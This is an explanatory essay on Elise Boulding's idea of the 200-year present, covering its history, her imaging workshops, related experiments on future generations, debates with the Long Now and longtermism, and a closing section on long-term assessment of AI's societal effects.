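# Elise Boulding's 200-year present and the long-term stewardship of AI

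## What is the 200-year present, and where did the idea come from?

In 1978, the sociologist Elise Boulding (1920–2010) proposed that people think of the present they live in as a span of 200 years. This "200-year present" begins a hundred years ago, when today's centenarians were born, and ends a hundred years from now, when today's newborns would turn 100. On 6 December 2026, for example, it runs from 6 December 1926 to 6 December 2126.

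Elise Boulding was a Norwegian-born American Quaker and one of the founders of peace research, the academic study of how societies prevent and end violent conflict. She also translated *The Image of the Future*, a history by the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak of how civilisations have pictured their futures. Translating it drew her into future studies.

### Boulding's life

Boulding came to the United States from Oslo at the age of three, when Norwegian engineers like her father were having trouble finding work at home. The family spoke only Norwegian among themselves, and her mother's stories made her think of Norway as a safe place to go if another war came. Germany invaded Norway in 1940, while she was a senior in college. In an oral history recorded by Weiss (2001), *Transcript of Interview of Elise Boulding*, she said her peace activism began with that shock. She found the Quakers at about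 the same time. She met the English economist Kenneth Boulding at one of their meetings, and they became engaged eighteen days later.

Their five children were born between 1947 and 1955. During her eighteen years as a full-time homemaker, she volunteered at the Center for Conflict Resolution in Ann Arbor, which her husband had helped to start. The staff had no time to answer letters from peace researchers abroad and were throwing them away. She took the letters out of the wastebasket, typed up extracts and sent them as a newsletter to everyone who had written. The International Peace Research Association grew out of that newsletter. She returned to graduate school once the children were older. According to Rutgers' *Elise Boulding*, she taught at the University of Colorado from 1967 to 1978 and at Dartmouth College from 1978 to 1985.

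### Polak's thesis

Polak began *The Image of the Future* in The Hague in 1951. He had spent years of the war in hiding as a Jew, and many of the European thinkers he admired had died or gone underground. Boulding (1970) wrote in *Futurology and the Imaging Capacity of the West* that he felt an urgent need to warn his Western colleagues that their capacity for vision was failing. The book's Dutch title, *De toekomst is verleden tijd*, means "the future is past tense". Boulding met Polak by chance, found she could read his Dutch because she knew Norwegian and German, and published her English translation in 1961.

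*A Disarmed World* (1977) gives Boulding's fullest short account of Polak's thesis. In Polak's reading of several thousand years of history, the societies that flourished were the ones that imagined something quite different from the life around them. Most of these visions found no following, but a few resonated widely, energised the people who shared them and drew the whole society towards making them real. In this account, each great civilisation took its shape from images that came before it.

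Polak thought the West had lost the ability to imagine new futures because it had realized its earlier ones. The Renaissance and the Enlightenment had supplied powerful images of the future, but as Europeans turned these into fact, planning replaced vision and left "moment-ridden societies". He believed people could recover the ability if they noticed its loss and worked to cultivate it. Boulding later put the thesis more bluntly in an interview with Portilla, *Elise Boulding* (2003), saying that societies with positive images of the future act creatively and those with negative images wither away, with many cases in between. In *Why Imagine The Future?* (2009), she described societies with negative images as living "bounded by the present".

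This is hard to test as an explanation of history. An already thriving society may find it easier to be hopeful, in which case the images are a result of its success and not the cause. Historians are also more likely to remember the visions that people realised than equally stirring ones that led nowhere. Boulding conceded that whether such images matter "depends on one's reading of history".

Boulding also had her own objection to Polak's programme. Most of the images in the history books seemed to her to show the conquest of land, nature or other people, and she saw no point in restoring the West's imagination if it would only produce more of those. She looked for a different tradition and found a recurring image of a peaceful, abundant garden among Greeks, Norse farmers and Middle Eastern nomads, some of whom were notable warriors.

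Boulding's interest was practical, because the peace movement wanted disarmament but could not describe a disarmed world. In the summer of 1963 a seminar in Denmark spent a week on that subject, and its economists produced a great deal of analysis but, as she recalled, "not one word about what the future would look like". She thought Americans in the 1970s talked constantly about alternative futures, yet few could imagine anything between their present way of life and catastrophe. She called the missing activity *imaging the future*, which meant deliberately picturing a society quite unlike the present one so that people could work towards it. She later ran workshops to teach it.

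### The 1978 paper

In "The Dynamics of Imaging Futures" (*World Future Society Bulletin*, September–October 1978), Boulding argued that forecasters and planners had good methods, but that these methods depended on a capacity "to imagine otherness" which they did not provide. She also believed that planners' time horizons were shrinking, and that better data and bigger computers had hidden this from them. That could easily happen, because a team whose five-year model becomes more detailed every season feels it is making progress and may not notice that nobody has asked about year thirty.

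Boulding attributed the shrinking horizon to *temporal exhaustion*. She wrote that someone who is "mentally out of breath all the time from dealing with the present" has no energy left for imaging the future. Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, quotes the passage in his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. Polak had explained the loss of vision by the history of a whole civilisation, whereas Boulding explained it by individual tiredness, which can affect even people who sincerely want to think further ahead.

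She had experienced the condition herself. According to Friends Journal, her habit of taking on too much led to periods of physical and emotional exhaustion. She dealt with them by withdrawing, once for a year alone in a cabin in the Colorado mountains. When Portilla asked in 2003 about the most common obstacle in her work, she first mentioned getting overloaded.

Boulding's remedy for people with no energy left for the future was to enlarge the present to two hundred years, a century back and a century forward. She proposed treating the late nineteenth century and the late twenty-first as part of the same stretch of time as this week's troubles, so that the troubles take up less of it. She didn't mean that people should forecast the year 2078. Two centuries also suit the purpose because, as Brand explains it, they reach from grandparents to grandchildren, "people to whom we feel responsible",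 though Brand himself wanted a far longer frame. Boulding did consider longer spans. In a note on nuclear waste, she treated its disposal as a special case and added that she was not asking people to subject every action to "a 10,000 year test".

Boulding wrote that the exercise "will not make us prophets or seers", but that it can give people "an at-homeness with our changing times". She compared this to the way parents live among their children. Parents cannot predict what a child will become, but they have watched the infant turn into the schoolchild and they expect the adolescent, so each new stage is a change in someone they know. A visitor who sees the family only once, during a tantrum, doesn't have that history. On this analogy, people who keep a century of change in mind would meet the next upheaval more as the parent does than as the visitor.

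Hurried people very probably do plan badly, but a new definition of "the present" may not make them feel less hurried. The analogy with parents is weak here because parents are at home with their children after spending years with them, whereas most people know the 1920s only from books and relatives. Boulding's reliance on grandparents and great-grandparents partly answers this, since they can supply some of the missing familiarity.

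No known use of the phrase predates 1978. Boulding's *A Disarmed World*, published in 1977, contains most of the surrounding ideas, including Polak's thesis, the complaint about one-year and five-year plans, and a survey of peacemaking that goes back to Hammurabi, but it doesn't mention the 200-year present. She used the phrase for the rest of her life. The last conversation in *Into Full Flower*, a book of her dialogues with the Buddhist leader Daisaku Ikeda published in the year she died, is titled "The Two-hundred-year Present."

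### The fixed window

Boulding gave her most exact definition of the 200-year present in a speech on 3 November 1995, when she accepted an award for her peace work. The span runs from 3 November 1895, when people turning 100 on the day of the speech were born, to 3 November 2095, when babies born on that day would turn 100. The online transcript, *Toward a Culture of Peace in the 21st Century* (1995), gives the starting date as "November 3, 1995", which must be a slip for 1895.

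She told Portilla much the same in 2003, calling the idea "a way of thinking about change". The Long Now Foundation has since reprinted that version.

The 200-year present runs from a hundred years before a given date to a hundred years after it. On 6 December 2026, it runs from 1926 to 2126. Someone born at the start of that period was 12 when the Second World War broke out and 18 when the United Nations was founded. A child born today would be 73 at the start of 2100, with almost 27 years of the period still to come.

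Because the window is measured from today, it moves forward one day every day, and older events drop out of it. In 1995 Boulding used the early part of the window to show her audience that they were "not inventing peace from scratch". She pointed to the teachers who were developing peace education around the turn of the century, and to the campaigns of the same period for international law and arbitration. She said there were about two hundred transnational associations of private citizens at the start of the twentieth century and twenty thousand by 1995. (Her 1977 article had put the figure at roughly 3,000, so she may have been counting more kinds of group by 1995.) Much of that early history now lies outside the window, including the First Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and the founding of the League of Nations.

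She was not strict about the boundaries. In the same speech she proposed thinking of ten generations, "five generations back and five forward", which span two hundred years if each generation lasts twenty years, but two hundred and fifty if each lasts twenty-five. She also told Portilla that she took comfort from the limited lifespan of superpowers, and one of her two examples was the fall of Rome, which happened long before the 200-year present begins.

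Later writers often loosen the definition in another way. The Metta Center's *200 year present*, a short online entry that credits Boulding with the term, defines the span as the lives of the oldest and youngest people alive, or "approximately 200 years". This is a fair paraphrase, but it changes the rule. The oldest living people are usually well past 110, so the span starts a decade or more earlier, and it ends with the death of the youngest person, which nobody can date in advance. Boulding avoids both problems by using hundredth birthdays, which are fixed dates even if no baby born today lives that long.

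### The chain of personal contact

Boulding also taught a personal version of the exercise, in which the dates depend on each person's life. John Paul Lederach, a Mennonite peacebuilder who counts her among his most important mentors, described it on stage with the radio host Krista Tippett in *The Ingredients of Social Courage* (2018). He asked the audience to go back to the youngest age they could remember, think of the oldest person who had held them, and work out roughly when that person was born. Then he asked them to think of the youngest member of their extended family and estimate the decade in which that child might die after a long, healthy life. After her students did this, Boulding would tell them that the people who had held them and the people whose lives they would touch spanned a 200-year present.

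Lederach's first date comes from his Great-Grandma Miller and falls in the 1850s, not long before the American Civil War. He gave no closing date, but 2108 is plausible if the youngest child in the family was born in 2018, the year of the conversation, and lives to 90. If Miller was born in 1855, the chain would then be 253 years long. It would be exactly 200 years long only if the child died in 2055, aged 37.

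The length of any such chain is the gap between the two births plus the lifespan of the younger person. In the fixed window, both numbers are always 100. In the personal version they vary from family to family, and 200 years is a round figure for the totals that families tend to have. The gap can be very large because the oldest person need not still be alive. Lederach's great-grandmother belonged to a generation that had died out long before 2018, but he remembered her. The total can also be less than 200 years. If someone's oldest link is a grandmother born in 1950, and their youngest relative is born in 2026 and lives to 90, the chain is 166 years long.

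Both versions measure time in human lives and place the person measuring it somewhere in the middle. Boulding seems to have regarded them as one idea. In 1995 she gave her audience the calendar dates and immediately described the grandparents and great-grandchildren whose lives cover those years. In 2003 she said that she and Portilla would each have had contact with people from many parts of the span.

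The two versions still suit different uses. The fixed window gives everyone in a room the same two dates, whether or not they have children or know who their grandparents were, so a committee can ask what it wants to be true by 2126 and know that its members mean the same year. But it gives them no particular person to care about at either end. Lederach's exercise starts from a particular old woman and a particular baby, and he used it in 2018 to help an audience distressed by American politics see their moment as one stage in a long change. But no two people who do the exercise will be talking about quite the same stretch of time.

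## How is it practised, and does thinking in generations change decisions?

Boulding used the 200-year present mainly to argue that large social changes take several generations, and that many of the changes people want are already under way. A peace campaign will usually look like a failure after five years, but over a century it may turn out to be one stage of a change that has made substantial progress.

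Boulding already argued this way in her 1977 article, a year before she published the idea of the 200-year present. One of her examples was the great powers' effort to end the slave trade, which ran from 1776 to 1890, when sixteen nations signed an agreement against it. No one who was an adult when it began lived to see it finish. Another was the slow growth of what she called the "world club" of states, which was European until China, Japan, Persia and Siam took part in the First Hague Peace Conference in 1899. Latin American republics joined in 1907, and Middle Eastern countries after the League of Nations was founded in 1919.

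Boulding also thought people tend to miss such changes while they are happening. She cited the sociologist Charles Moskos, who had studied United Nations peacekeepers. These soldiers had all trained for combat, but soldiers of every nationality worked out nonviolent ways of doing their job in the field. She expected by-products of this kind to matter more in the twenty-first century.

### Counting the associations

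Boulding's main example was the growth of international citizens' associations, from about 200 in 1900 to 3,000 in her 1977 article and 20,000 in her 1995 speech. She referred readers to the 1974 *Yearbook of International Organizations* for the 3,000 figure, but gave no source or definition for the 20,000.

Her terms also changed, from "transnational nongovernmental networks" in 1977 to "people's associations" in 1995, a label she applied very broadly. The implied growth rate is another reason for caution. It is a little under 4% a year from 200 associations in 1900 to 3,000 in the mid-1970s, but about 10% a year from then to 20,000 in 1995. The earlier claim, of a roughly fifteenfold rise in three quarters of a century, is safer.

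We could learn little about peace even from a reliable count, since both world wars happened during the period of growth. Slow change can also go in directions Boulding feared. Arsenals also took generations to build. In a blog post, Michelson (2011) reads her 200-year present as containing both the basis for a world culture of peace and the possibility of "conflict, chaos and Armageddon". Campaigners can learn from a longer view that they have predecessors, but not which of several slow trends will prevail.

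### The imaging workshops

In the late 1970s Boulding and the futurist Warren Ziegler began developing a workshop in imaging the future, which usually asked people to picture a world without weapons about thirty years ahead. SOIF's *Imagining a non-violent world* places it in a long tradition of futures work on peace, much of it overlooked, alongside that of Robert Jungk and Johan Galtung. (SOIF is the School of International Futures.)

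Boulding's biographer Mary Lee Morrison later adapted the workshop to climate change, using Boulding's notes and her copy of Ziegler's 1982 handbook. *Imaging a Fossil Free Future* (Morrison, 2013) describes the procedure in detail. The workshop ideally takes a weekend, because people need time to stop thinking from the standpoint of the present.

Participants warm up by recalling the sights, sounds and smells of a happy memory. They then choose three or four hopes for the world thirty years from now and share them. To enter that world, they imagine stepping through a gap in a thick hedge, which closes behind them. From then on, they talk about the year they came from in the past tense.

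Participants look around the imagined future and ask the people they meet about schools, laws, food, work and family life. At this stage nobody asks whether any of it is practical. They draw what they have seen and describe it to a small group. The group then examines the pictures more critically, asking what is good about the world they show, how it would affect people and what new problems it might produce. Each group combines its members' pictures into a diagram of a whole society.

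Still imagining themselves in the future, participants then "remember" how that society came about, working backwards year by year to the present and naming the events that led to it. Finally, they each decide what they will do in the coming week, month and year to help bring it about, and with whom.

People who suppose that disarmament has happened and work backwards have to think of what caused it, whereas people who start from today's politics and ask whether it is likely will probably think of obstacles. The causes may still be fanciful. The groups do discuss plausibility, but the method has no step that reliably rules out fanciful causes.

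Morrison explains that thirty years is long enough for substantial change but short enough that many participants may live to see it. A workshop held in December 2026 would be set in about 2056, seventy years before the 200-year present ends.

The workshops cover part of the coming century in the 200-year present. They make much less use of the past century, which comes in mainly through whatever history the facilitator tells at the start. Boulding linked the 200-year present to imagining the future in her 1995 speech, where she explained the concept and went on to say that "we can't work for what we can't imagine". But the two ideas also conflict, because her history suggests that changes as large as the end of war take several generations, while the workshop asks people to picture such a change within one. Thirty years makes sense as a way to motivate people, but as an estimate it is much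 more optimistic than her own examples support.

### The workshop at Norfolk prison

Boulding ran a one-day version for prisoners at the Massachusetts Correctional Institution at Norfolk around 1999. She doubted that men with so little control over their own lives could see themselves as agents of change, and she shortened the leap to ten years to make it less daunting. She describes the day in *A Journey into the Future* (2002).

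The men's drawings showed open country, lakes, farms and villages, and people singing, fishing, praying and building homes for the homeless. Sunlight, lamps and lighthouses appeared repeatedly. Two men drew bombs falling on a city, captioned with a plea that this must not happen. In small groups, the men worked out the institutions that would keep such a world going and performed short pantomimes of life there.

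They then remembered the decade's history, in which the United States elected its first woman president in 2000 and the United Nations became an "Earth Survival Organization" in 2002. The dismantling of prisons as places of punishment began in 2004, and crime fell. By 2009 the last nuclear weapons were gone. Boulding acknowledged that these changes would have taken at least the usual thirty years, and that everyone had tacitly agreed to speed up time.

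The commitments at the end were far more modest. The most common was to find inner peace and develop as a person, for example by studying or becoming more patient. Others promised to help people, write letters or a book, join a programme on alternatives to violence, or consume less. A prisoner could do these things, but it is hard to see how most of them would lead to the abolition of nuclear weapons.

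Boulding concluded from her prison workshop that people vastly underestimate what prisoners can do. The men who took part already attended the prison's weekly Meetings for Worship, so they were not a cross-section of its inmates. She was also struck that they pictured the same bright, green, sociable world as the activists, diplomats, soldiers and teachers in her other workshops. In her essay on why people should imagine the future, she took this recurrence, which she also saw in ancient utopias, as a sign that the process was sound. But the format alone could produce some of the similarity, because it asks everyone to begin with a pleasant memory and then visit a world at peace.

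### Evidence on the workshops

Boulding wrote in 2002 that she and her colleagues had found that the workshops "actually empowered people in their peace activism", but she gave no figures. She had studied the matter more closely in *Image and action in peace building* (1988), which compares three groups of participants from very different backgrounds. All three created positive images of a world without weapons, but the images varied with the group's background, which qualifies her later remarks about sameness. She also examined how people's readiness to act related to how intense their images were and how much those images mattered to them.

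People who feel ready to act at the end of a workshop may not be acting a year later. Even if those with more vivid images were readier to act, the images might not be the cause, since committed people may put more into the exercise. Boulding treated the subject as unfinished and asked what research could make the workshops more effective. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the workshops, and no evaluation of any kind of the 200-year present as a way of making decisions.

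### Speaking for people not yet born

The closest experiments come from Future Design, a research programme proposed by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo. In them, one member of a group, called an "imaginary future generation", speaks for people who will live later.

Saijo and colleagues ran the first test in 2014 at Kochi University of Technology and published it in 2017. Groups of three students, each representing one generation, took turns choosing between two sums of money to share. Each group had ten minutes to decide. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, the next group's two options each fell by 900 yen. If it took the smaller sum, the next group faced the same choice. If every group took the larger sum, the fifth generation would have nothing to share.

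In some of the lines, the experimenters told one member of each group to negotiate for later groups, although that member's pay, like everyone else's, depended on the present group's choice. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) review this research and report that 28% of groups without a representative (7 of 25) chose the sustainable option, which was the smaller sum, compared with 60% of groups with one (21 of 35). The representatives also seem to have persuaded other members of their groups. Just over half of the ordinary members in groups with a representative ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of members in the other groups.

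The effect is large, but the 60 decisions came from only twelve lines, and each group could see what the earlier groups in its line had chosen. The students may also have done what they thought their professors wanted.

The result did not hold in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023) report a version of the game played by adults from many occupations, in which the representative was called the "minister of future". About 30% of groups chose sustainably whether or not they had a minister. In rural Bangladesh, a representative did make a significant difference, according to Kuo and colleagues.

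Shahrier and colleagues think the city result reflects a shortage of "prosocial" people, meaning those who chose to share evenly with a stranger in a separate test. About 60% of the Kochi students were prosocial, compared with only about 20% of the people in Dhaka. This explanation doesn't fit the Kochi data well, because the representative there helped most in groups that were not entirely prosocial. Perhaps a representative can help only if at least one group member is sympathetic.

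The same team then tried a stronger method in Dhaka. All three members of each group first imagined that they belonged to the next generation and discussed what they would ask of the present one. They then returned to their real position and discussed what to choose. If the two answers differed, they decided by anonymous vote. This time 81% of groups (39 of 48) chose sustainably.

The role-playing sessions took place more than a year after the others and drew different people, which weakens the comparison. The published percentages imply that 15 of the 48 role-playing groups had no prosocial member, against 53 of the 84 earlier groups. That difference doesn't explain the result, because among groups with no prosocial member, 12 of the 15 that role-played chose sustainably, compared with only 4 of the 53 others. The extra discussion and the secret vote may have contributed. *Intergenerational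 sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) also reports more sustainable choices after role play in a one-person version of the game, which suggests that the change of perspective has some effect without group discussion. Kuo and colleagues put the increase at 15.8%.

Outside these games, the findings are mixed. Kuo and colleagues surveyed people in Taiwan in 2021 and asked a random half of them to imagine the lives of future generations and answer on their behalf. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%. Nobody had to pay the tax, and every respondent received the same small voucher. Kuo and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

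None of these experiments tests Boulding's idea. They give people a role to play on behalf of strangers, whereas she asked people to notice ties they already have, to the grandparents who held them and the children they will know. In the games, the next "generation" may be other participants in a nearby waiting room. The experiments also mostly leave out the past. Kuo and colleagues mention a partial exception, in which participants judge old decisions, so as to feel gratitude or regret towards earlier generations, before taking the viewpoint of a future one. Researchers have used this method in studies of forest management and financial policy. A direct test of Boulding's exercise would compare groups that worked out their own family chains before playing the game with groups that spent the same time on something else.

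There is some reason to expect that thinking in generations changes decisions, though perhaps not quite in the way Boulding wanted. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies with more than 3,000 participants in total. People chose sustainably more often when they believed the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and more selfishly when an outside group would benefit. This held both for groups the researchers had made up and for Japanese and Chinese nationality. A stronger feeling of responsibility for future generations accounted for part of the favouritism. Thinking about the generations of one's own family might well strengthen that feeling, but the peaceful world Boulding was working towards would also require people to care about other families' great-grandchildren.

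## Why two hundred years and not ten thousand?

In *The Clock of the Long Now*, Stewart Brand introduces the 200-year present and then argues for a span a hundred times as long. He grants that two hundred years is good, with "emotional comfort and behavioral discipline in it", but thinks it "too readily imaginable, too incremental" to change a culture's outlook, because he believes outlooks change in jumps.

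Brand prefers ten thousand years because he dates civilisation from the first farming villages, roughly that long ago. *Time, bits, and nickel* (Momméja 2024) credits the futurist Peter Schwartz with setting the Long Now at 20,000 years, half of them behind us and half ahead. *Deep Time and Secular Time* (Skrimshire 2019) quotes Kevin Kelly, another of the Long Now Foundation's leading figures, on the reason for this symmetry. A clock that runs for 10,000 years measures out a future as long as civilisation's past, which places people alive now in the middle of the story. Kelly calls this "an implicit statement of optimism". We can't infer how long civilisation will last from the age of farming, so the symmetry is a choice, as it is in Boulding's version.

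Brand makes ten thousand years less daunting by counting it in generations. If each lasts twenty-five years, there are only four hundred of them, and the first pharaohs lived two hundred generations ago. He wants people to learn to think of the last ten thousand years as last week and the next ten thousand as next week.

Most of Brand's practical examples cover far less than ten thousand years. A nine-year study in Africa concluded that burning could not stop trees from taking over grassland. A forty-year study found that annual burning worked well, but that it took more than a decade of fires to stop the roots from resprouting. The carbon dioxide measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii had run for about forty years when Brand wrote, and the farming experiments at Rothamsted, near London, for just over 150. These are good arguments against five-year thinking, but two hundred years is long enough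 for all of them. The examples that need more time are mostly natural records that nobody planned, such as 33,000 years of pollen in the nests of wood rats.

In a post about Boulding, Long Now later wrote that her idea "anticipated our Long Now", and that seeing oneself in the middle of history helps on very short timescales as well as very long ones. This weakens Brand's objection, because if being in the middle is what matters, two hundred years may be enough for most purposes.

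Boulding could also reply that her readers need a span they can easily imagine. She was writing for people too tired to imagine any future, and ten thousand years would be an odd span to offer them. In her 1995 speech, she said the 200-year present includes "people who have been or will be part of our lives". People feel responsible for those they have held or expect to hold, and that feeling probably weakens after a few generations. Skrimshire describes a common assumption, which the philosopher Derek Parfit analysed, that nobody can be expected to care as much about people in 10,000 years as about people in 100.

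Others who reason from family ties look somewhat further ahead than Boulding. Metafuture describes a school of "future generations thinking" that extends the family seven generations in each direction, and compares this to Boulding's extended present. Boulding mentioned the Native American practice of planning for the seventh generation, but only five of the ten generations in her 200-year present lie in the future.

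Brand's objection has some force on Boulding's own terms, since she too thought societies flourish by imagining something very different from the life around them. But she thought the difference should come from what people imagined, while Brand looked for it in how far ahead they looked. Someone who adopts the 200-year present without imagining a different society may well end up with the incremental outlook Brand complained about.

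### Nuclear waste

Boulding made only one explicit exception to her 200-year horizon, for nuclear waste. In a 1978 note, she exempted other actions from a 10,000-year test but conceded that everything humanity does has a cumulative long-term effect on the planet. Her reading on nuclear waste included a 1976 article in *Science*, "Rad-Wastes and the Next Civilization".

The note doesn't explain why this waste is a special case. The likely reason is that the waste stays dangerous for longer than any institution has lasted, and people who inherit a leaking repository may be unable to repair it. Planners already look much further ahead than 10,000 years. The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti spent 32 months in Finland studying the experts behind a repository about 1,500 feet below the islet of Olkiluoto. He explains in *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond* that they forecast glaciations, earthquakes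 and floods over tens or even hundreds of thousands of years.

On this reasoning, burning fossil fuels is also an exception, like nuclear waste. Skrimshire cites an estimate that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere will take 400,000 years to return to its pre-industrial level.

A hundred years can still be a demanding test. Skrimshire's *Confessing Anthropocene* describes the ethicist Kristin Shrader-Frechette's 1993 argument against burying nuclear waste. She saw no historical evidence that current technology could protect people from leaks, accidents and intrusion for even one century. If she was right, burial fails within Boulding's horizon, and we can reject it without forecasting the next ice age.

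### Criticisms of the Clock

The Long Now Foundation's best-known project is a clock designed to run for 10,000 years inside a mountain in Texas. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos owns the site and has contributed $42 million. Bastian (2024), in *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, calls the project "chronowashing", by analogy with greenwashing. She means that a display of concern about time distracts from harmful conduct, in this case Amazon's encouragement of impulse buying and its use of short, insecure contracts. By her calculation, an Amazon delivery driver would have to work at least 1,346 years to earn what Bezos gave.

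Bastian argues more generally that the length of a time frame matters less than the relationships it supports. She says that when people describe environmental damage as a future problem, they overlook those it has already hurt. She cites research that attributes nine million premature deaths in 2019 to pollution.

Boulding's idea is less open to this criticism because it starts from relationships and treats the past century as part of the present. It resembles the alternative Bastian prefers, "kinship time", in which the philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte traces the risks of climate change to people's failure to take responsibility for one another. But a company could advertise a 200-year outlook as insincerely as a 10,000-year one. People can also tell a flattering history of the past century, or think only of their own families.

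Ialenti, who went camping with Long Now members in Nevada, thinks both the Clock's admirers and its critics exaggerate. He points out that the film *The Smurfs 2* cost $105 million, and that members described the Clock to him as a "piece of theater" meant to provoke debate. These points are a fair answer to complaints about extravagance, but not to Bastian's complaint about how Amazon treats its workers.

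Skrimshire objects that the Clock represents the future as an indefinite extension of the present and makes that future a consolation for today's crises. He identifies the same consolation in the work of climate scientist Curt Stager, who suggests that current emissions may spare people in the distant future an ice age. Stager asks how several centuries of unwelcome change compare with many millennia of possible benefit.

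The part about extending the present applies directly to Boulding, who called her 200-year span a "present", took comfort from it, and hoped it would make people feel at home in changing times. But her span is too short for Stager's comparison, because the benefits he has in mind would come tens of thousands of years after it ends.

### Longtermism

Longtermism is a claim about ethics, whereas the Long Now is mainly an attempt to change habits of thought. The philosopher William MacAskill defines longtermism as the idea "that positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time" (quoted in Kemper 2024, *Deep Time and Microtime*). Longtermists count everyone who may ever live, so even ten thousand years is short to them. Cargill and John (2021), in *The Long View*, imagine conscious life lasting until the last stars have gone out.

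The case for a strong version of longtermism depends on how many people may live in the future. As Cargill and John summarise it, if future people matter as much as present ones and may vastly outnumber them, then improving civilisation's long-term course matters far more than anything we can do to improve the world today.

Boulding's boundary depends instead on people alive now. Suppose a government can choose between two stores for toxic waste. The first will begin to leak in 2090 and the second in 2300, and either leak would make a thousand people seriously ill. A child born in 2026 would be about 64 in 2090, so the first leak would harm people who are children today. Nobody now alive will be around in 2300. A longtermist would count the two harms equally if they were equally certain. In Boulding's frame, only the first leak falls within the 200-year present. The second will not enter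 it until 2200.

Longtermists can defend equal treatment of future people by comparing time with space. Third Bit's *What We Owe the Future*, a 2026 essay that shares its title with a book by MacAskill, points out that we don't think we owe less to someone suffering in a country we have never visited. It is hard to see why distance in time should reduce our obligations if distance in space doesn't.

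However, the same essay objects that once we count trillions of possible people, they always outweigh the living. It also warns that the powerful can claim to act for people who do not exist yet and so cannot contradict them. Kemper accuses the technology industry of funding longtermism partly because it distracts from present injustices.

Future people outnumber the living by much less in Boulding's frame than over ten thousand years. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, about 13 billion people would be born in the next century, compared with more than 8 billion alive today. Their interests matter a great deal, but not so much that the living hardly count. People not yet born still can't vote, so a shorter horizon only partly solves the problem of others claiming to speak for them.

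### The non-identity problem

For most of those 13 billion people, it is also hard to say that a bad choice of ours harmed them, because our choices affect which people will exist. Parfit made this philosophical puzzle famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

Suppose the store that leaks in 2090 is part of a cheap industrial programme, and the government could have chosen a safer, more expensive one. The choice affects where people work and live, and therefore whom they meet and when they have children. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. After a few decades, almost nobody born under the cheap programme would have been born under the safer one.

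A woman born in 2060 under the cheap programme might fall ill at 30 because of the leak. Under the safe programme, she would never have existed. If her life is worth living despite the illness, the cheap programme does not seem to have made her worse off. Yet most people would say the government did something wrong.

The problem doesn't arise for anyone already born or conceived when the government decides. A baby alive then will exist whichever programme the government chooses. At 64 she will be ill under the cheap programme and well under the other, so the cheap programme harms her in the ordinary sense. The problem begins to arise for people conceived later, as the effects of the choice spread, long before 2126. So although all the victims of the 2090 leak would live within the 200-year present, the government would clearly have harmed only some of them. For the others, probably the majority,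 this is much harder to say.

Third Bit concludes that we need to base our arguments on the conditions we leave behind, not on harm to identifiable victims. It proposes that we act as trustees and leave our grandchildren, and their grandchildren, as many choices as we had. A duty to leave safe drinking water to whoever is alive in 2090 does not depend on who those people are. But the same duty applies to whoever is alive in 2300, so it gives no reason to stop after a hundred years.

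### Does the frame justify its own limit?

Fading sympathy explains why people might stop at about a hundred years, but it does not show that they should. People also tend to feel less for foreigners than for their neighbours, but few moral philosophers would take this as proof that a foreigner's illness matters less.

Boulding could not defend her limit by counting only people who already exist, because she explicitly included grandchildren and great-grandchildren, many of them not yet born. Some philosophers hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and a strict version of this view counts only existing people. On that version, our concern would end at roughly Boulding's limit, since nearly everyone alive now will be dead by 2126, but it would also exclude anyone born in 2060.

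Uncertainty is a better reason to give the distant future less weight. Skrimshire notes that because humanity might become extinct, even people who value all generations equally have some reason to discount the interests of later ones. If the risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 94% chance of surviving to 2090 and a 76% chance of surviving to 2300, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another ten thousand years. The leak of 2300 would then still deserve about four-fifths as much weight as the leak of 2090. The weight declines gradually, with no sudden drop in 2126.

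The best defence of the limit may be that responsibility can pass from one generation to the next. People alive in 2126 will have a 200-year present that extends to 2226, and they will know far more than we do about the problems of their time. If each generation looks a century ahead, someone will always be looking after the next hundred years. This arrangement is sensible as long as later generations can correct what earlier ones did. The leak of 2300 can reasonably be left to people in 2200 if they will know about the store and be able to repair it. Otherwise, the responsibility falls on the people who build the store, even though the leak is well outside their 200-year present.

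## What can the frame offer to people deciding about AI?

No substantial work on AI appears to use Boulding's 200-year present by name. Several writers ask people to judge AI by its effects on later generations, and one project shares her 100-year horizon, but none of them builds on her work.

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz designed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence after commissioning a panel in 2008 on AI's long-term effects on society. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the plan to repeat the assessment periodically and offer new guidance each time. A panel in 2060 can correct what earlier panels got wrong, so nobody has to forecast a century of AI.

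### The nearest arguments of 2026

In an essay for an Elon University report on resilience in the age of AI, Wallach (2026), the founding director of Longpath Labs, urges people to become "great ancestors", meaning people who anticipate how AI will affect those not yet born. He asks governments to use foresight and scenario planning so they can act before harms become entrenched. He also wants limits on uses of AI that undermine dignity or agency, though he doesn't name any. He complains that AI speeds up change while leaving less time for reflection, which is close to Boulding's idea of temporal exhaustion.

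Lederach described Boulding's exercise to Krista Tippett on stage in 2018, but her essay on AI, On Being's *On Our Lives with AI*, doesn't mention it. She calls people "in some sense parents" of AI models, which take in the stories people tell about them. On this view, constantly predicting that AI will turn out badly is like telling a small child every morning how terrible it is. She addresses everyone and makes no specific demand of developers or governments. Models do train on what people write about AI, but it is much less clear that they respond to it as a child would.

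Pérez-Ortiz (2026), a computer scientist at University College London, makes the most detailed demands. In *Position*, she argues that developers should judge AI by its effects on the whole planet over time, because a system can succeed at its task and still make things worse. In research she cites, self-driving technology cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by an average of 21%. But people travel more when travel is easier, and over their full life cycle self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than ordinary electric ones.

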